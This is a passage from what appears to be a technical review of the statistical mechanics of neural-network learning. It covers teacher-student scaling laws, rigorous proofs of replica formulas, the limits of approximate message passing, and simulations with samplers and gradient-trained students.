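The unlearned units contribute the sum of i^(−2b) over i > k_c, which is of order k_c^(1−2b). This equals k_c × k_c^(−2b), and k_c^(−2b) is of order d/n, so the unlearned units contribute as much as the learned ones, up to a constant. The total is

ε ~ k_c d/n ~ (n/d)^(1/(2b) − 1)

Once n reaches about k^(2b) d, the student has found all k units and k_c stops growing. More data then only refine the weights, and the error falls as kd/n. The error falls more slowly before that point because more data also add new units to estimate.

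For b = 1, k_c grows as √(n/d) and the error falls as 1/√(n/d), so quadrupling the number of examples doubles the number of learned units and halves the error. After the student has found every unit, quadrupling the number of examples reduces the error to a quarter. The table gives solutions of the equations for a purely cubic activation with k = 1,000 units and as much noise as signal (Δ = 1). The error is expressed as a percentage of the variance of the teacher's noiseless output.

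| n/d | Units learned | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 19 | 5.1% |
| 10,000 | 64 | 1.5% |
| 100,000 | 203 | 0.44% |
| 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.010% |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.0010% |

In the first row, with one example per weight, the student has found only 19 of the 1,000 units, but they account for most of the output. It needs about 2,400 examples per weight to find the weakest unit. If all readouts were equal, every unit would have vᵢ² = 1/k, and the student would learn none of them until n was of order kd.

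By the same reasoning, if the student has only k_s < k_c units, the teacher's remaining units leave an error of order k_s^(1−2b). For b = 1, doubling the student's width therefore halves the error.

The one-unit argument assumes that the remaining error is Gaussian and that each overlap settles on a fixed value. Nguyen and Barbier did not prove either assumption. For readouts of similar size, the argument reproduces the replica result of Barbier and colleagues. Earlier work on narrower networks had already found the same exponents. Nguyen and Barbier's sampling experiments confirm the predicted overlaps and errors, but not k_c itself, because the sampler started with the first k_c units equal to the teacher's.

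A second hidden layer removes the slower of the two scaling laws. With k₁ units in the first hidden layer, the student learns nothing until n is of order k₁d, when it begins to learn both layers together. From then on, the error falls as k₁d/n for every distribution of readouts, although the number of second-layer units that the student learns still follows a power law. The one-layer result is therefore a less convincing explanation of the slow power laws seen in deep networks.

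### Are language models in this regime?

Barbier and colleagues argue that large language models train in a similar regime, because training uses computing power most efficiently when the numbers of parameters and training tokens (words or pieces of words) grow in equal proportion. This is a good reason to study networks whose data and parameters grow together, rather than networks with a fixed number of units or unlimited width. It is weaker evidence that language models are close to a specialisation transition, because that depends on the actual ratio of tokens to parameters.

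The rule of equal proportion comes from DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments of 2022, which suggested about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers often exceed this ratio because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. In 2024, Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. The largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, was trained on a similar amount of data, or fewer than 40 tokens per parameter.

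The theory formally covers any fixed ratio of examples to weights, but 1,900 is far above the roughly ten examples per weight at which the last transition occurs in the example with two readout sizes. If feature importance follows a power law, many features could still be unlearned at such a ratio, as in the table, where the weakest unit requires 2,400 examples per weight.

The two ratios are also hard to compare. In the theory, each example is an independent Gaussian input labelled with one real number. A token is one of many thousands of possibilities and depends strongly on the tokens before it, so nobody knows how many of the theory's examples it is equivalent to. Barbier and colleagues hope only that some of their insights remain "qualitatively relevant" for the networks used in practice.

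## What has been proved

Physicists used the replica method, which has unproved steps, to derive most of the formulas for matched and mismatched learners. Mathematicians have since proved many of these formulas by other methods. The proofs cover almost every case of interest for single-layer networks with a matched student, but only some cases for mismatched students and wide networks.

### The theorem for generalised linear models

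The most general theorem for a matched student is the one that Barbier and colleagues proved for generalised linear models. The teacher's labels are

y = φ(z, a) + √Δ × noise, where z = w*·x/√d

Here φ is the output function, a is a random variable that allows for random outputs such as flipped labels, and the noise is standard Gaussian. The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The teacher's weights are independent draws from a prior that has a finite third moment and allows at least two values.
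- The input components are independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and bounded third moments. They need not be Gaussian.
- The output function is continuous almost everywhere, and some moment of the output above the second stays bounded as d grows.
- Either Δ is positive, or the output function takes only whole-number values, such as class labels.

The last assumption excludes continuous labels without noise. For example, in noiseless linear regression with more examples than coefficients, the data determine the coefficients exactly, and the free entropy has no finite limit. Any positive Δ, however small, avoids this. The assumption about the inputs is more restrictive in practice, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent.

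Under these assumptions, the free entropy converges to the replica formula, the maximum over q of the minimum over q̂ of ψ(q̂) + αΨ(q) − q̂q/2. Before this theorem, mathematicians had proved the formula only for linear regression with Gaussian noise.

The maximising value q* also determines the estimation errors for almost every α. If the teacher's weights have mean square 1 and finite moments of every order, the posterior average estimates each weight with a mean squared error of 1 − q*. When the output is the same for z and −z, the learner cannot determine the overall sign of the weights. The theorem then applies to the products of pairs of weights, which the learner can estimate with a mean squared error of 1 − q*².

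The smallest possible mean squared error of a prediction is the average variance of the output given √q* V, as in the replica calculation:

E[φ(z, a)²] − E[m(V)²]

Here z and V are standard Gaussian, and m(V) is the average of φ(√q* V + √(1 − q*) u, a) over a and a standard Gaussian u. If the new labels contain the additional noise, the error in predicting them is larger by Δ.

For a noiseless sign perceptron, the formula gives (2/π) arccos(q*), which is twice the Gibbs learner's error rate. The theorem therefore confirms the replica learning curve for the Gibbs learner. The curve for the majority vote follows from the convergence of the overlap. The theorem also confirms the jump to perfect generalisation for weights of ±1, 27 years after Györgyi predicted it.

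### A path to a simpler problem

The proof relies on adaptive interpolation, which Barbier and Macris introduced in *The adaptive interpolation method* (2017). Guerra and Toninelli had earlier studied spin glasses by gradually changing a hard problem into an easy one and tracking the free entropy. They fixed the path from one to the other in advance, whereas Barbier and Macris choose it to suit the problem.

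At time t, which runs from 0 to 1, the teacher generates each label from

√(1 − t) z + √R₂ V + √(t − R₂) U

instead of from z. V and U are new standard Gaussian variables for each example, and the learner knows V but not U. The learner also receives a noisy reading of every teacher weight, with signal-to-noise ratio R₁. Both R₁ and R₂ start near zero. R₁ grows at a rate q̂(t) and R₂ at a rate q(t), and the mathematician is free to choose these rates.

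At t = 0 this is the original learning problem. At t = 1 the labels no longer depend on the teacher's weights, so the problem splits into n problems about one U each and d problems about one weight each. Their free entropies are the functions Ψ and ψ in the replica formula.

The free entropy of the original problem equals the value at t = 1 minus the total change along the path. After some simplification with the Nishimori identities, this gives

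f = ψ(∫q̂ dt) + αΨ(∫q dt) − ½ ∫ q̂(t) q(t) dt + remainder

up to terms that vanish as d grows. The remainder is an average of a product of two factors. One of them stays bounded on average, and the other is Q − q(t), where Q is the overlap between the teacher and a posterior draw at time t.

If Q hardly varies, setting q(t) equal to the average of Q therefore makes the remainder vanish. That average depends on the path up to time t, so this choice gives a differential equation for the path, which has a unique solution.

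The Nishimori identities and a little side information ensure that Q hardly varies. The side information comes from starting R₁ and R₂ at small positive values, and the bound on the variance of Q holds on average over these starting values. For the averaging to work at later times too, paths that start at different values must not bunch together, which means that the map from the starting values to (R₁, R₂) at time t must have a Jacobian determinant of at least 1. Barbier and colleagues proved this for a single overlap.

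Their bound on the variance of Q is of order d^(−1/8), which for a million weights is 0.18 times an unspecified constant. The theorem therefore describes the limit of large d, and in practice one needs simulations to find out how close a network of realistic size comes to it.

### Matching bounds

Two choices of q̂(t) complete the proof. The first is a constant q̂, for which the expression for f becomes the replica formula at that q̂ and at the average of q(t). So f is at least the minimum of the formula over q. This holds for every constant q̂, so f is also at least the maximum over q̂ of this minimum.

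For the upper bound, the choice is q̂(t) = 2αΨ′(q(t)). Because ψ and Ψ are convex, Jensen's inequality shows that f is at most the average over the path of

ψ(q̂(t)) + αΨ(q(t)) − q̂(t)q(t)/2

The choice of q̂(t) ensures that q(t) minimises this expression at every time, so f cannot exceed the maximum over q̂ of the minimum over q. The two bounds are equal. A further convexity argument shows that minimising over q̂ first and then maximising over q gives the same value, as in the theorem.

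Linear regression with α = 1 and Δ = 0.25 illustrates the second path. The fixed-point equations give q* ≈ 0.61 and q̂ ≈ 1.56. At the start of the path, the examples are as informative about each weight as a direct reading with signal-to-noise ratio 1.56. Halfway along, the examples contribute 0.78 and the direct readings contribute the other 0.78. The total stays at 1.56 along the whole path, so the overlap stays at 0.61.

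### The committee machine

*The committee machine* (Aubin, Maillard and colleagues, 2018) uses the same method to derive a formula for networks with a fixed number k of hidden units. The formula has the same form, except that the single overlap q becomes a k × k matrix of overlaps between student and teacher units, and ψ and Ψ become the free entropies of problems with k unknowns. The basic proof requires Gaussian inputs, weights from a bounded range and a smooth, bounded output function, but Aubin and colleagues note that approximation arguments extend it to Gaussian weights and sign units.

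The theorem rests on one unproved assumption, which is that paths with different starting values again do not bunch together, now that R₁ and R₂ are matrices. A sufficient condition is that increasing either matrix does not, on balance, reduce the corresponding growth rate. This has been proved for R₁, which is the signal-to-noise ratio of a linear measurement, because a better measurement raises the overlap. The same argument does not apply to R₂, which affects the labels through the nonlinear output function. It seems plausible that giving the learner more information about the random part of the labels never reduces the growth rate on balance, but for k > 1 this remains an assumption.

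For two hidden units with weights of ±1, the formula predicts a jump to perfect generalisation at α ≈ 1.54. This is consistent with a lower bound from a simple counting argument. The output is 0 when the two units disagree, so there are three possible labels, and each label carries at most 1.5 bits. The teacher has 2d binary weights, so perfect generalisation requires at least about 1.33d examples.

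To solve the equations for many hidden units (large k), Aubin and colleagues had to go beyond the theorem and assume that the overlap matrix has the same two-valued form that Pérez Ortiz and colleagues assumed. Under this assumption, the specialisation transition for Gaussian weights and sign units is at α ≈ 7.65k. Aubin and colleagues could also prove convergence of the overlaps only with a small amount of side information.

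### Perceptrons without a matched teacher

The Nishimori identities do not apply when the labels are random, because there is no teacher to exchange with a posterior draw. This is the case in Gardner's original problem, where she calculated the fraction of all weight vectors on a sphere that fit n random labels, possibly with a required margin.

Talagrand proved the replica-symmetric formula for a broad class of perceptrons with ±1 weights at sufficiently high temperature. For continuous weights, he showed that the overlap concentrates at high temperature and small α. Shcherbina and Tirozzi (2001), in *On the Volume of the Intersection of a Sphere with Random Half Spaces*, announced a proof of Gardner's formula. The full version, *Rigorous Solution to the Gardner Problem*, covers all values of α. They used the cavity method, which compares a large system with one that has one more component.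 Stojnic (2013), in *Another look at the Gardner problem*, reproved many of the results in a simpler framework.

For continuous weights, the proofs use convexity in place of the Nishimori identities, as they do for convex losses. Convexity is unavailable when the weights are ±1, and proofs of the free-entropy formula cover far fewer cases. Talagrand proved the formula for small α, and Bolthausen, Nakajima, Sun and Xu (2022) gave a new proof, also for small α, that covers a larger class of output functions.

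### Why mismatch makes proofs harder

A single overlap is enough to describe a matched student, but a mismatched student requires three quantities, each with its own conjugate parameter: the average squared length of a posterior draw, the overlap between two draws, and the overlap between a draw and the truth. The Nishimori identities fail in the mismatched case, so they can't be used to relate these three quantities, cancel terms in the derivative along the interpolation path, or prove that the overlaps concentrate.

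Camilli, Contucci and colleagues adapted the interpolation method to this case in *Variational Bounds for Perceptron Learning from Structured Data* (2026). Their student is a perceptron with a convex loss and a log-concave prior, trained at any positive temperature to separate two Gaussian classes. As in the proof for other log-concave posteriors, the Brascamp-Lieb inequality controls the overlaps. The Prékopa–Leindler theorem ensures that averaging over Gaussian variables preserves log-concavity, which provides some of the convexity that the proof needs.

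The proof gives a lower and an upper bound on the free entropy. The bounds differ only in the order of maximising over the squared length and minimising over one conjugate parameter. This order can change the result. For example, for the function (x − y)² with x and y between 0 and 1, minimising over y first and then maximising over x gives 0, but maximising over x first and then minimising over y gives ¼.

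Camilli and colleagues found numerically that their two bounds coincide for common losses at several temperatures, amounts of data and strengths of regularisation, but they did not find a general proof. Where the bounds coincide, the free entropy has an exact formula. The formulas for the training and generalisation errors also require the bounds to coincide for slightly altered losses.

Results are more complete for students that minimise a convex loss, which corresponds to the zero-temperature limit. Several proofs give exact errors for regularised classifiers by comparing the random problem with a simpler Gaussian one. Chen and El Alaoui proved a formula for the typical error of randomly drawn interpolators when α is small.

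### Wide networks with few examples

When n grows only in proportion to d, the optimal student of a wide network learns just the linear component of the teacher. Camilli, Tieplova and colleagues proved this for any fixed number of layers in *Information-theoretic reduction of deep neural networks to linear models* (2025), confirming a 2023 conjecture by Cui and colleagues. They assume that all weights are Gaussian and that the activation is odd with bounded first and second derivatives, which includes tanh but not ReLU.

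The proof removes one hidden layer at a time. In each step, an interpolation replaces the last layer's activation with a linear function plus independent Gaussian noise, whose variance equals that of the activation's nonlinear part. The last step leaves a generalised linear model, to which the theorem of Barbier and colleagues applies.

With the activation tanh(2z), a second hidden layer reduces the linear signal's share of the output variance from 84% to 73%, so depth makes the equivalent linear problem harder. The equivalence is between the best possible errors in two separate problems, each with its own teacher and data, so a linear student trained on the network's data need not reach the same error.

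If all layers have width d, the difference in information per example between the two problems is at most of order

(1 + √(n/d) + n/d)/√d

This vanishes whenever n grows more slowly than d^(3/2). Replica calculations predict that networks with odd activations stay effectively linear until n is of order d², but the proof only covers n below the d^(3/2) scale. For d = 10,000, d^(3/2) is a million examples and d² is 100 million.

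### Wide networks with n of order d²

The quadratic activation is the main case with a proof at this scale. Maillard and colleagues predicted its optimal error in 2024 using non-rigorous methods. *Fundamental Limits of Matrix Sensing* (Xu, Maillard and colleagues, 2025) then proved the prediction for Gaussian weights, equal readouts and a small amount of output noise.

Such a network is a linear model in the products of pairs of input components, with the matrix S as its unknown. The proof has three parts:

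- A universality argument shows that one can replace the matrix of input products with a symmetric matrix of Gaussian entries without changing the limit.
- Adaptive interpolation then works much as it does for a generalised linear model, except that the simple problem at the end of the path is to recover the whole matrix S from a noisy copy.
- Earlier work on removing noise from large random matrices supplies the free entropy of that problem.

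The proof leaves out the case k = d because Xu and colleagues lacked an inequality needed to show that the free entropy concentrates. They regard this as a technical difficulty, and they expect the output noise is not essential either.

For other activations, the cubic and higher components prevent this reduction to a linear problem. The formula that Barbier and colleagues derived for general activations still depends on the replica method and on the assumption that the outputs are jointly Gaussian. Nguyen and Barbier's scaling laws are also unproved.

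The table lists the main results. "Matched" describes the student, and a wide network is one whose hidden widths grow in proportion to d.

| Model | Data scale | Predicted quantity | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised linear model, matched | n ∝ d | Free entropy, estimation error, generalisation error | Proved |
| Committee machine with fixed k, matched | n ∝ d | Free entropy | Proved under an assumption about the interpolation path |
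| Perceptron with continuous weights, random labels | n ∝ d | Volume of weights that fit the data | Proved |
| Perceptron with ±1 weights, random labels | n ∝ d, small α | Free entropy | Proved |
| Perceptron with convex loss at positive temperature, two Gaussian classes | n ∝ d | Free entropy, training error, generalisation error | Proved under the assumption that two bounds agree |
| Random linear interpolator | n ∝ d, small α | Generalisation error | Proved |
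| Wide deep network with odd activation, matched | n grows more slowly than d^(3/2) | Generalisation error | Proved |
| Wide network with one hidden layer and quadratic activation, matched | n ∝ d² | Generalisation error | Proved for k/d ≠ 1 |
| Wide network with one hidden layer and general activation, matched | n ∝ d² | Generalisation error, specialisation | Heuristic |
| Wide network with several hidden layers, matched | n ∝ d² | Generalisation error, specialisation by layer | Heuristic |
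| Wide network with power-law readouts, matched | n much larger than d | Number of learned units, scaling of the error | Heuristic |

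## Message passing and the limits of efficient algorithms

The theorem for generalised linear models gives the lowest possible error, but not a practical way to reach it. With only 100 weights of ±1, the exact posterior average is already a sum over about 10³⁰ students. Generalised approximate message passing (GAMP) is a fast iterative algorithm that estimates this average without computing the sum. Theorists can calculate GAMP's error exactly for large d and compare it with the lowest possible error.

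### One iteration

For every weight, GAMP keeps an estimate ŵᵢ of the posterior average and a variance vᵢ. For every example, it keeps a prediction ω of the teacher's inner product z = w*·x/√d, and a number g that measures how far the label moves this prediction. At the start, ŵᵢ and vᵢ are the mean and variance of the prior, and every g is zero. In the version that Barbier and colleagues give, one iteration has four steps:

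1. Predict each example. With V the average of all the vᵢ, set ω = x·ŵ/√d − Vg, using the g from the previous iteration.
2. Compare with the label. Treat z as Gaussian with mean ω and variance V, and calculate its mean again given the label y. The new g is the change in the mean, divided by V.
3. Combine the examples into a reading of each weight, Rᵢ = ŵᵢ + (1/(λ√d)) Σ xᵢg. The sum runs over the examples, and λ is α times the average of g².
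4. Update each weight. Treat Rᵢ as the true weight plus Gaussian noise of variance 1/λ, and combine it with the prior to get a new ŵᵢ and vᵢ. For weights of ±1, this gives ŵᵢ = tanh(λRᵢ).

In a sign perceptron with ω = 1 and V = 0.25, for example, the expected label +1 only moves the estimate of z from 1 to 1.03. The label −1, which has a probability of about 2%, moves it from 1 to −0.19. Surprising labels therefore have the most influence on the weights.

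The term −Vg in step 1, which physicists call the Onsager correction, removes self-feedback. In the previous iteration, each example shifted every weight's estimate by about vᵢxᵢg/√d. These shifts are tiny, but the product x·ŵ/√d multiplies each by the same xᵢ again, so they add up to about Vg, however large d is. Without the correction, the algorithm would count an example's own earlier influence as independent evidence about its label. The term ŵᵢ in step 3 removes the corresponding self-feedback for the weights.

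### State evolution

Because of these corrections, the readings Rᵢ behave for large d like the true weights plus independent Gaussian noise. Two numbers then describe the whole algorithm: the signal-to-noise ratio q̂ₜ of the readings at iteration t, and the overlap qₜ = w*·ŵ/d between the teacher and the estimate. They follow the equations

q̂ₜ = 2αΨ′(qₜ₋₁) and qₜ = 2ψ′(q̂ₜ)

known as state evolution. Mathematicians have proved them for any fixed number of iterations as d goes to infinity.

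For a sign perceptron with Gaussian weights at α = 1.04, the overlap starts at q = 0, rises to 0.40, 0.47 and 0.49 in three iterations, and converges to 0.50. The classification error falls to 28.3%, 25.8% and 25.2% in the same iterations and converges to the Bayes-optimal 25.0%. The first iteration is Hebb's rule, because every g is proportional to the label when q = 0, and its error matches the one in the earlier table.

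State evolution iterates the fixed-point equations of the replica calculation, so it can only stop at a critical point of the replica potential, ψ(q̂) + αΨ(q) − q̂q/2. Minimising this potential over q̂ leaves a function of q with slope αΨ′(q) − q̂/2, where q̂ is the reading quality needed for overlap q. Where the slope is positive, the examples provide a better reading than overlap q requires, so the next iteration raises the overlap. The algorithm therefore climbs the potential from q = 0 and stops at the first peak, which determines its error, while the highest peak gives the Bayes-optimal error.

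### The hard phase

GAMP is optimal if the first peak is also the highest. If a higher peak lies beyond it, the data allow a lower error than GAMP reaches, and the problem is in a hard phase. For the sign perceptron with ±1 weights, this phase extends from α ≈ 1.249 to α ≈ 1.493, where the first peak disappears. Throughout this range the optimal error is zero, but according to the fixed-point equations, GAMP's error falls only from about 19% to about 10%.

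For Gauss-Bernoulli weights, which are zero with some probability and otherwise Gaussian, Barbier and colleagues found no hard phase. The optimal error falls smoothly with α, and GAMP reaches it at every α.

The symmetric door, whose output ignores the sign of z, has a further threshold because q = 0 always solves its fixed-point equations. When both labels are equally frequent, each iteration multiplies a small overlap by 0.735α, so the overlap shrinks to zero if α is below 1/0.735 ≈ 1.36. Below this threshold, GAMP does no better than guessing. Perfect generalisation is possible in principle from α = 1, but GAMP reaches it only at α ≈ 1.566. Even above 1.36, the algorithm has to be moved slightly away from q = 0, which Barbier and colleagues did by giving it a very slightly wrong output function.

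Losing the sign has a similar effect on real-valued outputs. If the labels are exactly |z| and only a small fraction ρ of the weights are non-zero, α > ρ is enough in principle, but GAMP does no better than guessing below α = 1/2, no matter how small ρ is.

Aubin and colleagues extended the algorithm to the committee machine, where it keeps k estimates and a k × k covariance matrix for each input component. With two hidden units and Gaussian weights, they found no gap, and the units specialise continuously at α ≈ 2.04. With ±1 weights, GAMP specialises at α ≈ 1.58 but generalises perfectly only from α ≈ 1.99. In runs with d = 10,000, its errors closely matched the predictions of state evolution.

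For many hidden units and Gaussian weights, the gap grows with k. The optimal error stays at about 28% until specialisation at α ≈ 7.65k, where it drops suddenly, and then decays as 1.25k/α. The unspecialised solution remains stable, however, so GAMP stays at 28% for any α proportional to k. Aubin and colleagues concluded that GAMP cannot reach the optimal error until α is at least of order k². For k = 100, specialisation is possible in principle at about 765 examples per input dimension, while GAMP needs on the order of 10,000.

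| Problem | α needed in principle | α needed by GAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Sign perceptron, ±1 weights | 1.249 | 1.493 |
| Symmetric door, ±1 weights | 1 | 1.566 |
| Output \|z\|, Gaussian weights, no noise | 1 | 1.128 |
| Committee machine, k = 2, ±1 weights | 1.54 | 1.99 |
| Committee machine, large k, Gaussian weights | 7.65k | at least of order k² |

### Could a better algorithm exist?

Barbier and colleagues knew of no efficient algorithm that beat GAMP in the hard phase, and they conjectured that none exists. Efficient means that the running time grows only as a power of d. No one can yet prove the conjecture from standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP, because these concern the worst possible input, whereas here the data are random. Researchers instead prove that broad classes of algorithms fail.

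The sharpest result of this kind concerns a simpler problem, recovering a hidden vector from a noisy N × N matrix of products of its entries. In *Degree-o(n) optimality of Approximate Message Passing*, Fu, Jones and colleagues (2026) proved that, for almost every signal strength, no estimator that is a polynomial in the matrix entries has a lower error than message passing if its degree grows more slowly than N. Polynomials with a degree of order log N match message passing, and a degree of order N is enough to approach the Bayes-optimal error.

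A common rule of thumb equates polynomials of degree D with algorithms that run in time about N^D. If it holds here, beating message passing takes almost as long as summing over all possible hidden vectors. Li (2026), in *Almost Sharp Equivalence between Approximate Message Passing and Low-Degree Polynomials*, had independently proved a similar bound for hidden vectors with a non-zero mean, but only for degrees that grow more slowly than N^(1/60). For a million rows, N^(1/60) is about 1.3, so the extension to degrees just below N matters.

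This is strong evidence for the matrix problem, but the theorem does not cover perceptrons or committee machines. In some other problems, message passing is not the best efficient algorithm. In planted clique, for example, the task is to find a hidden group of mutually connected nodes in a random network of N nodes. According to *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025), message passing finds groups larger than √(N/e), or about 61 nodes for N = 10,000. Slower polynomial-time algorithms can find groups smaller by any constant factor. Fu and colleagues note that low-degree polynomials also beat message passing in tensor PCA, which replaces the noisy matrix with an array of three or more dimensions.

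An improvement by a constant factor would matter for the ±1 perceptron, where 1.493 is only 20% above 1.249. It would not close the gap in large committee machines, because that gap grows with k. The evidence that hard phases exist is therefore stronger than the evidence for exactly where they end.

### Exact solutions without noise

Lattice methods need fewer examples than message passing in some noiseless problems. In *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021) recovered a teacher with outputs |w*·x| from d + 1 examples in polynomial time, as an earlier lattice algorithm had done. For d = 1,000 that is 1,001 examples, while GAMP needs about 1,128.

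The idea is to recover the missing signs. Any d + 1 inputs in d dimensions are linearly dependent, so there are coefficients c, which one can calculate, such that the sum of cx over the examples is zero. The corresponding sum of c(w*·x) is then also zero. Each w*·x is the label y times an unknown sign s, which gives

Σ s c y = 0

Here c and y are known real numbers, and every s is +1 or −1. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) algorithm finds such relations with small integer coefficients. Once the signs are known, solving linear equations recovers the teacher up to its overall sign.

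The method needs extremely precise labels. Song and colleagues proved that it can learn a neuron with a cosine output when the noise is at most about exp(−d³). They also showed that if the noise shrinks only as a power of d, learning a rapidly oscillating cosine is at least as hard as lattice problems that cryptographers rely on. The running time of LLL also grows roughly as d⁶, which is 10¹⁸ for d = 1,000.

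Lattice methods can also beat the polynomial bounds. In *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering*, Zadik, Song and colleagues (2021) separated two clusters with d + 1 samples, whereas low-degree polynomials need about d². The clusters have zero width along the direction that separates them, and the algorithm fails if there is a little noise in that direction.

These exceptions refute the general claim that no efficient algorithm beats message passing, but the claim remains plausible for noisy data. The ±1 perceptron is less clear. Its labels are noiseless, but each label is a sign and gives only an inequality, so the lattice argument does not carry over directly.

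### Wide clusters of solutions

Typical fitting students of the ±1 perceptron are isolated. Some algorithms still find fitting students easily when α is small, because they reach rare, wide clusters of them.

Malatesta and colleagues calculated the α up to which these clusters persist by counting groups of students that all fit the data and have a given mutual overlap. Above α ≈ 1.154, no such groups exist for overlaps in a certain interval. This overlap gap is an obstacle for stable algorithms, whose output changes only slightly when the data change slightly. If the training set were replaced bit by bit, the outputs would drift apart gradually, and at some point their overlap would have to fall inside the gap. The value 1.154 comes from a replica-symmetric calculation that becomes inconsistent for larger groups, and the true threshold may be lower.

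Fitting the data and finding the teacher therefore become hard at different points:

- Below α ≈ 1.154, algorithms can find a student that fits every example, but the data do not determine the teacher.
- From 1.154 to 1.249, other students than the teacher still fit, but they are isolated and stable algorithms cannot reach them.
- From 1.249 to 1.493, only the teacher fits, and it is equally out of reach.
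- Above 1.493, message passing finds the teacher.

If students are allowed to make some training errors, the wide clusters persist beyond α = 1.154 and through the whole hard phase. Malatesta and colleagues reached them using message passing at a finite temperature with reinforcement. Reinforcement adds a growing fraction of each weight's previous signal to its new one, which pushes the estimates towards ±1. The students found this way generalised well, although none had exactly the teacher's weights. At α = 1.3, the calculation also gives a lower generalisation error for students in wide clusters than for typical posterior draws at the same temperature.

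This is consistent with the conjecture about the hard phase, since the error remains well above the optimal value of zero. It also shows that requiring a perfect fit can make learning harder without being necessary for good predictions. Malatesta and colleagues leave open whether the wide clusters themselves make the teacher so hard to find.

### Predicting a gradient-trained network

An efficient algorithm reaches the Bayes-optimal curve outside a hard phase if it is given the prior and the output function. Inside a hard phase, the curve is only a lower bound on the error of a network trained by gradient descent, and the error of message passing is a more realistic target. According to Aubin and colleagues, gradient-based methods had not achieved a lower error than message passing in any matched model studied by 2018, even with overparameterised students.

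Gradient-based training can also do worse than message passing. Barbier and colleagues compared GAMP with standard software, which was not given the teacher's prior or output function. With Gauss-Bernoulli weights, logistic regression came very close to the optimal error. With ±1 weights, logistic regression did not generalise perfectly near α = 1.493, where GAMP does. For the symmetric door, a network with two hidden layers learned the rule only approximately and needed far more examples and iterations than GAMP. Two hidden units are enough to represent the rule, so the difficulty lay in finding the right weights.

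Other algorithms may therefore need more data than the GAMP threshold suggests. For the ±1 perceptron, Barbier and colleagues cite an older argument that metastable states trap sampling algorithms until at least α ≈ 1.628. GAMP also depends on random inputs, and Aubin and colleagues expect it to have trouble converging on structured data, where gradient descent still runs.

The committee machine is the most relevant of these examples to neural networks, because its hard phase comes from hidden units failing to specialise and does not require ±1 weights. With 20 examples per weight and many hidden units, the optimal error is about 6%. If gradient descent does no better than message passing, its error stays near 28%.

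## Simulations with sampled and gradient-trained students

For most activations, nobody has proved that the predicted errors of wide networks are correct, so simulations are the main evidence for them. Simulations also show whether training reaches these errors or ends at higher ones, as message passing does in large committee machines.

### Samplers that start at the teacher

Barbier and colleagues tested their formulas mainly with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method treats the weights as the position of a moving particle, gives it a random push, follows its motion, and then accepts or rejects the new position. In the long run, the positions are draws from the posterior. A full posterior average needs many draws, and Nguyen and Barbier report that each takes around 100 seconds on a graphics processor. The researchers therefore usually measured the mean squared error of single draws and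 halved it, which gives the Bayes-optimal error at equilibrium.

In one test, Barbier and colleagues used networks with d = 150 inputs, k = 75 hidden units, Gaussian readouts, and ReLU or tanh(2z) activations. For each amount of data, they measured the error on 100,000 new inputs and averaged it over ten teachers and training sets. The sampler started close to the teacher, and its errors followed the predicted curves.

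They also trained a random-feature model on the same task. In this model, the hidden weights stay at random values and only the readout weights are trained. It had 33,750 hidden units, giving it about three times as many adjustable parameters as the sampled network, which had 11,325. They tuned its regularisation by cross-validation, but the sampled network still predicted better. However, only the sampler started near the teacher, so the comparison shows how much a student could gain from the data by learning features, not how much it would gain through ordinary training.

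Barbier and colleagues tested whether outputs are jointly Gaussian using ReLU networks with d = 300 and k = 150, trained on 270,000 examples. They compared the moment generating function with its Gaussian formula at 441 points and found an average discrepancy of 1.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.6%. This supports the Gaussian assumption for typical outputs, but the comparison has little power to detect deviations in the far tails.

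Starting the sampler at the teacher makes these tests easier to pass. If the specialised state did not exist or were unstable, the sampler would drift away from the teacher. Agreement therefore shows that the state exists, is stable for the length of the run and has the predicted error, but not that a student without access to the teacher would find it, or even that most of the posterior weight lies there. In runs with d = 200, the sampler stayed in the specialised state even for some amounts of data where the theory gives the unspecialised state a higher free entropy.

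Barbier and colleagues also worked out a simpler theory, which ignores most of the correlations within the matrix S. They rejected it for ReLU networks partly because it predicts specialisation at a larger n/d² than they saw in the simulations. That is weak evidence, since a sampler that starts at the teacher can remain specialised below the true transition. The simpler theory also predicts the overlaps in the specialised state much less accurately, which is stronger evidence against it. For activations without a quadratic component, the two theories give the same answer, so simulations cannot distinguish them.

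Tests on deep networks are smaller. With three hidden layers, Barbier and colleagues had to reduce d from 50 to 30 for two of their data points because the sampler never left its starting point at larger d. A stuck sampler cannot confirm a prediction, even if its error happens to be close to the predicted value.

Nguyen and Barbier used the same approach for teachers with a few dominant units, with d = 200, k = 100 and a tanh(2z) activation. They tried readouts that were similar in size, readouts that decayed as one of two power laws, and readouts that decayed exponentially, averaging over 9 or 16 runs. The overlaps of individual units matched the predictions, although the sampler's starting point partly determined where the overlaps dropped to zero beyond the last learnable unit.

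### Random starts

From a random start, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo behaves very differently. Barbier and colleagues ran it on ReLU networks with two readout sizes at n/d² = 3, and on tanh networks with equal readouts at n/d² = 2.5. In both cases the error fell quickly to the value the theory predicts for an unspecialised student, then stayed there for longer in larger networks.

Training with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, led to a similar plateau. For ReLU networks with equal readouts, the error levelled off at twice the unspecialised Bayes error, which is also the error of a single posterior draw in the unspecialised state. For tanh networks, it levelled off close to the unspecialised Bayes error. A likely reason is that an unspecialised tanh student can learn only the linear component of the teacher, and in linear regression a single well-chosen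 estimate can be as good as the posterior average.

To measure how the length of the plateau depends on d, Barbier and colleagues counted the steps a student took to do better than the unspecialised solution, and fitted both an exponential and a power law to the counts. The Adam runs used ReLU networks at n/d² = 5 with very little label noise and a batch size tuned for each d. The Monte Carlo runs used an activation with quadratic and cubic components at n/d² = 1. All students received the teacher's readouts. The table gives χ², a measure of misfit, for the middle one of three thresholds.

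| Readouts | Adam, exponential | Adam, power law | Monte Carlo, exponential | Monte Carlo, power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 9.00 | 26.5 | 1.47 | 7.25 |
| ±1 | 6.84 | 17.4 | 2.12 | 7.70 |
| Gaussian | 0.76 | 2.31 | 0.44 | 0.53 |

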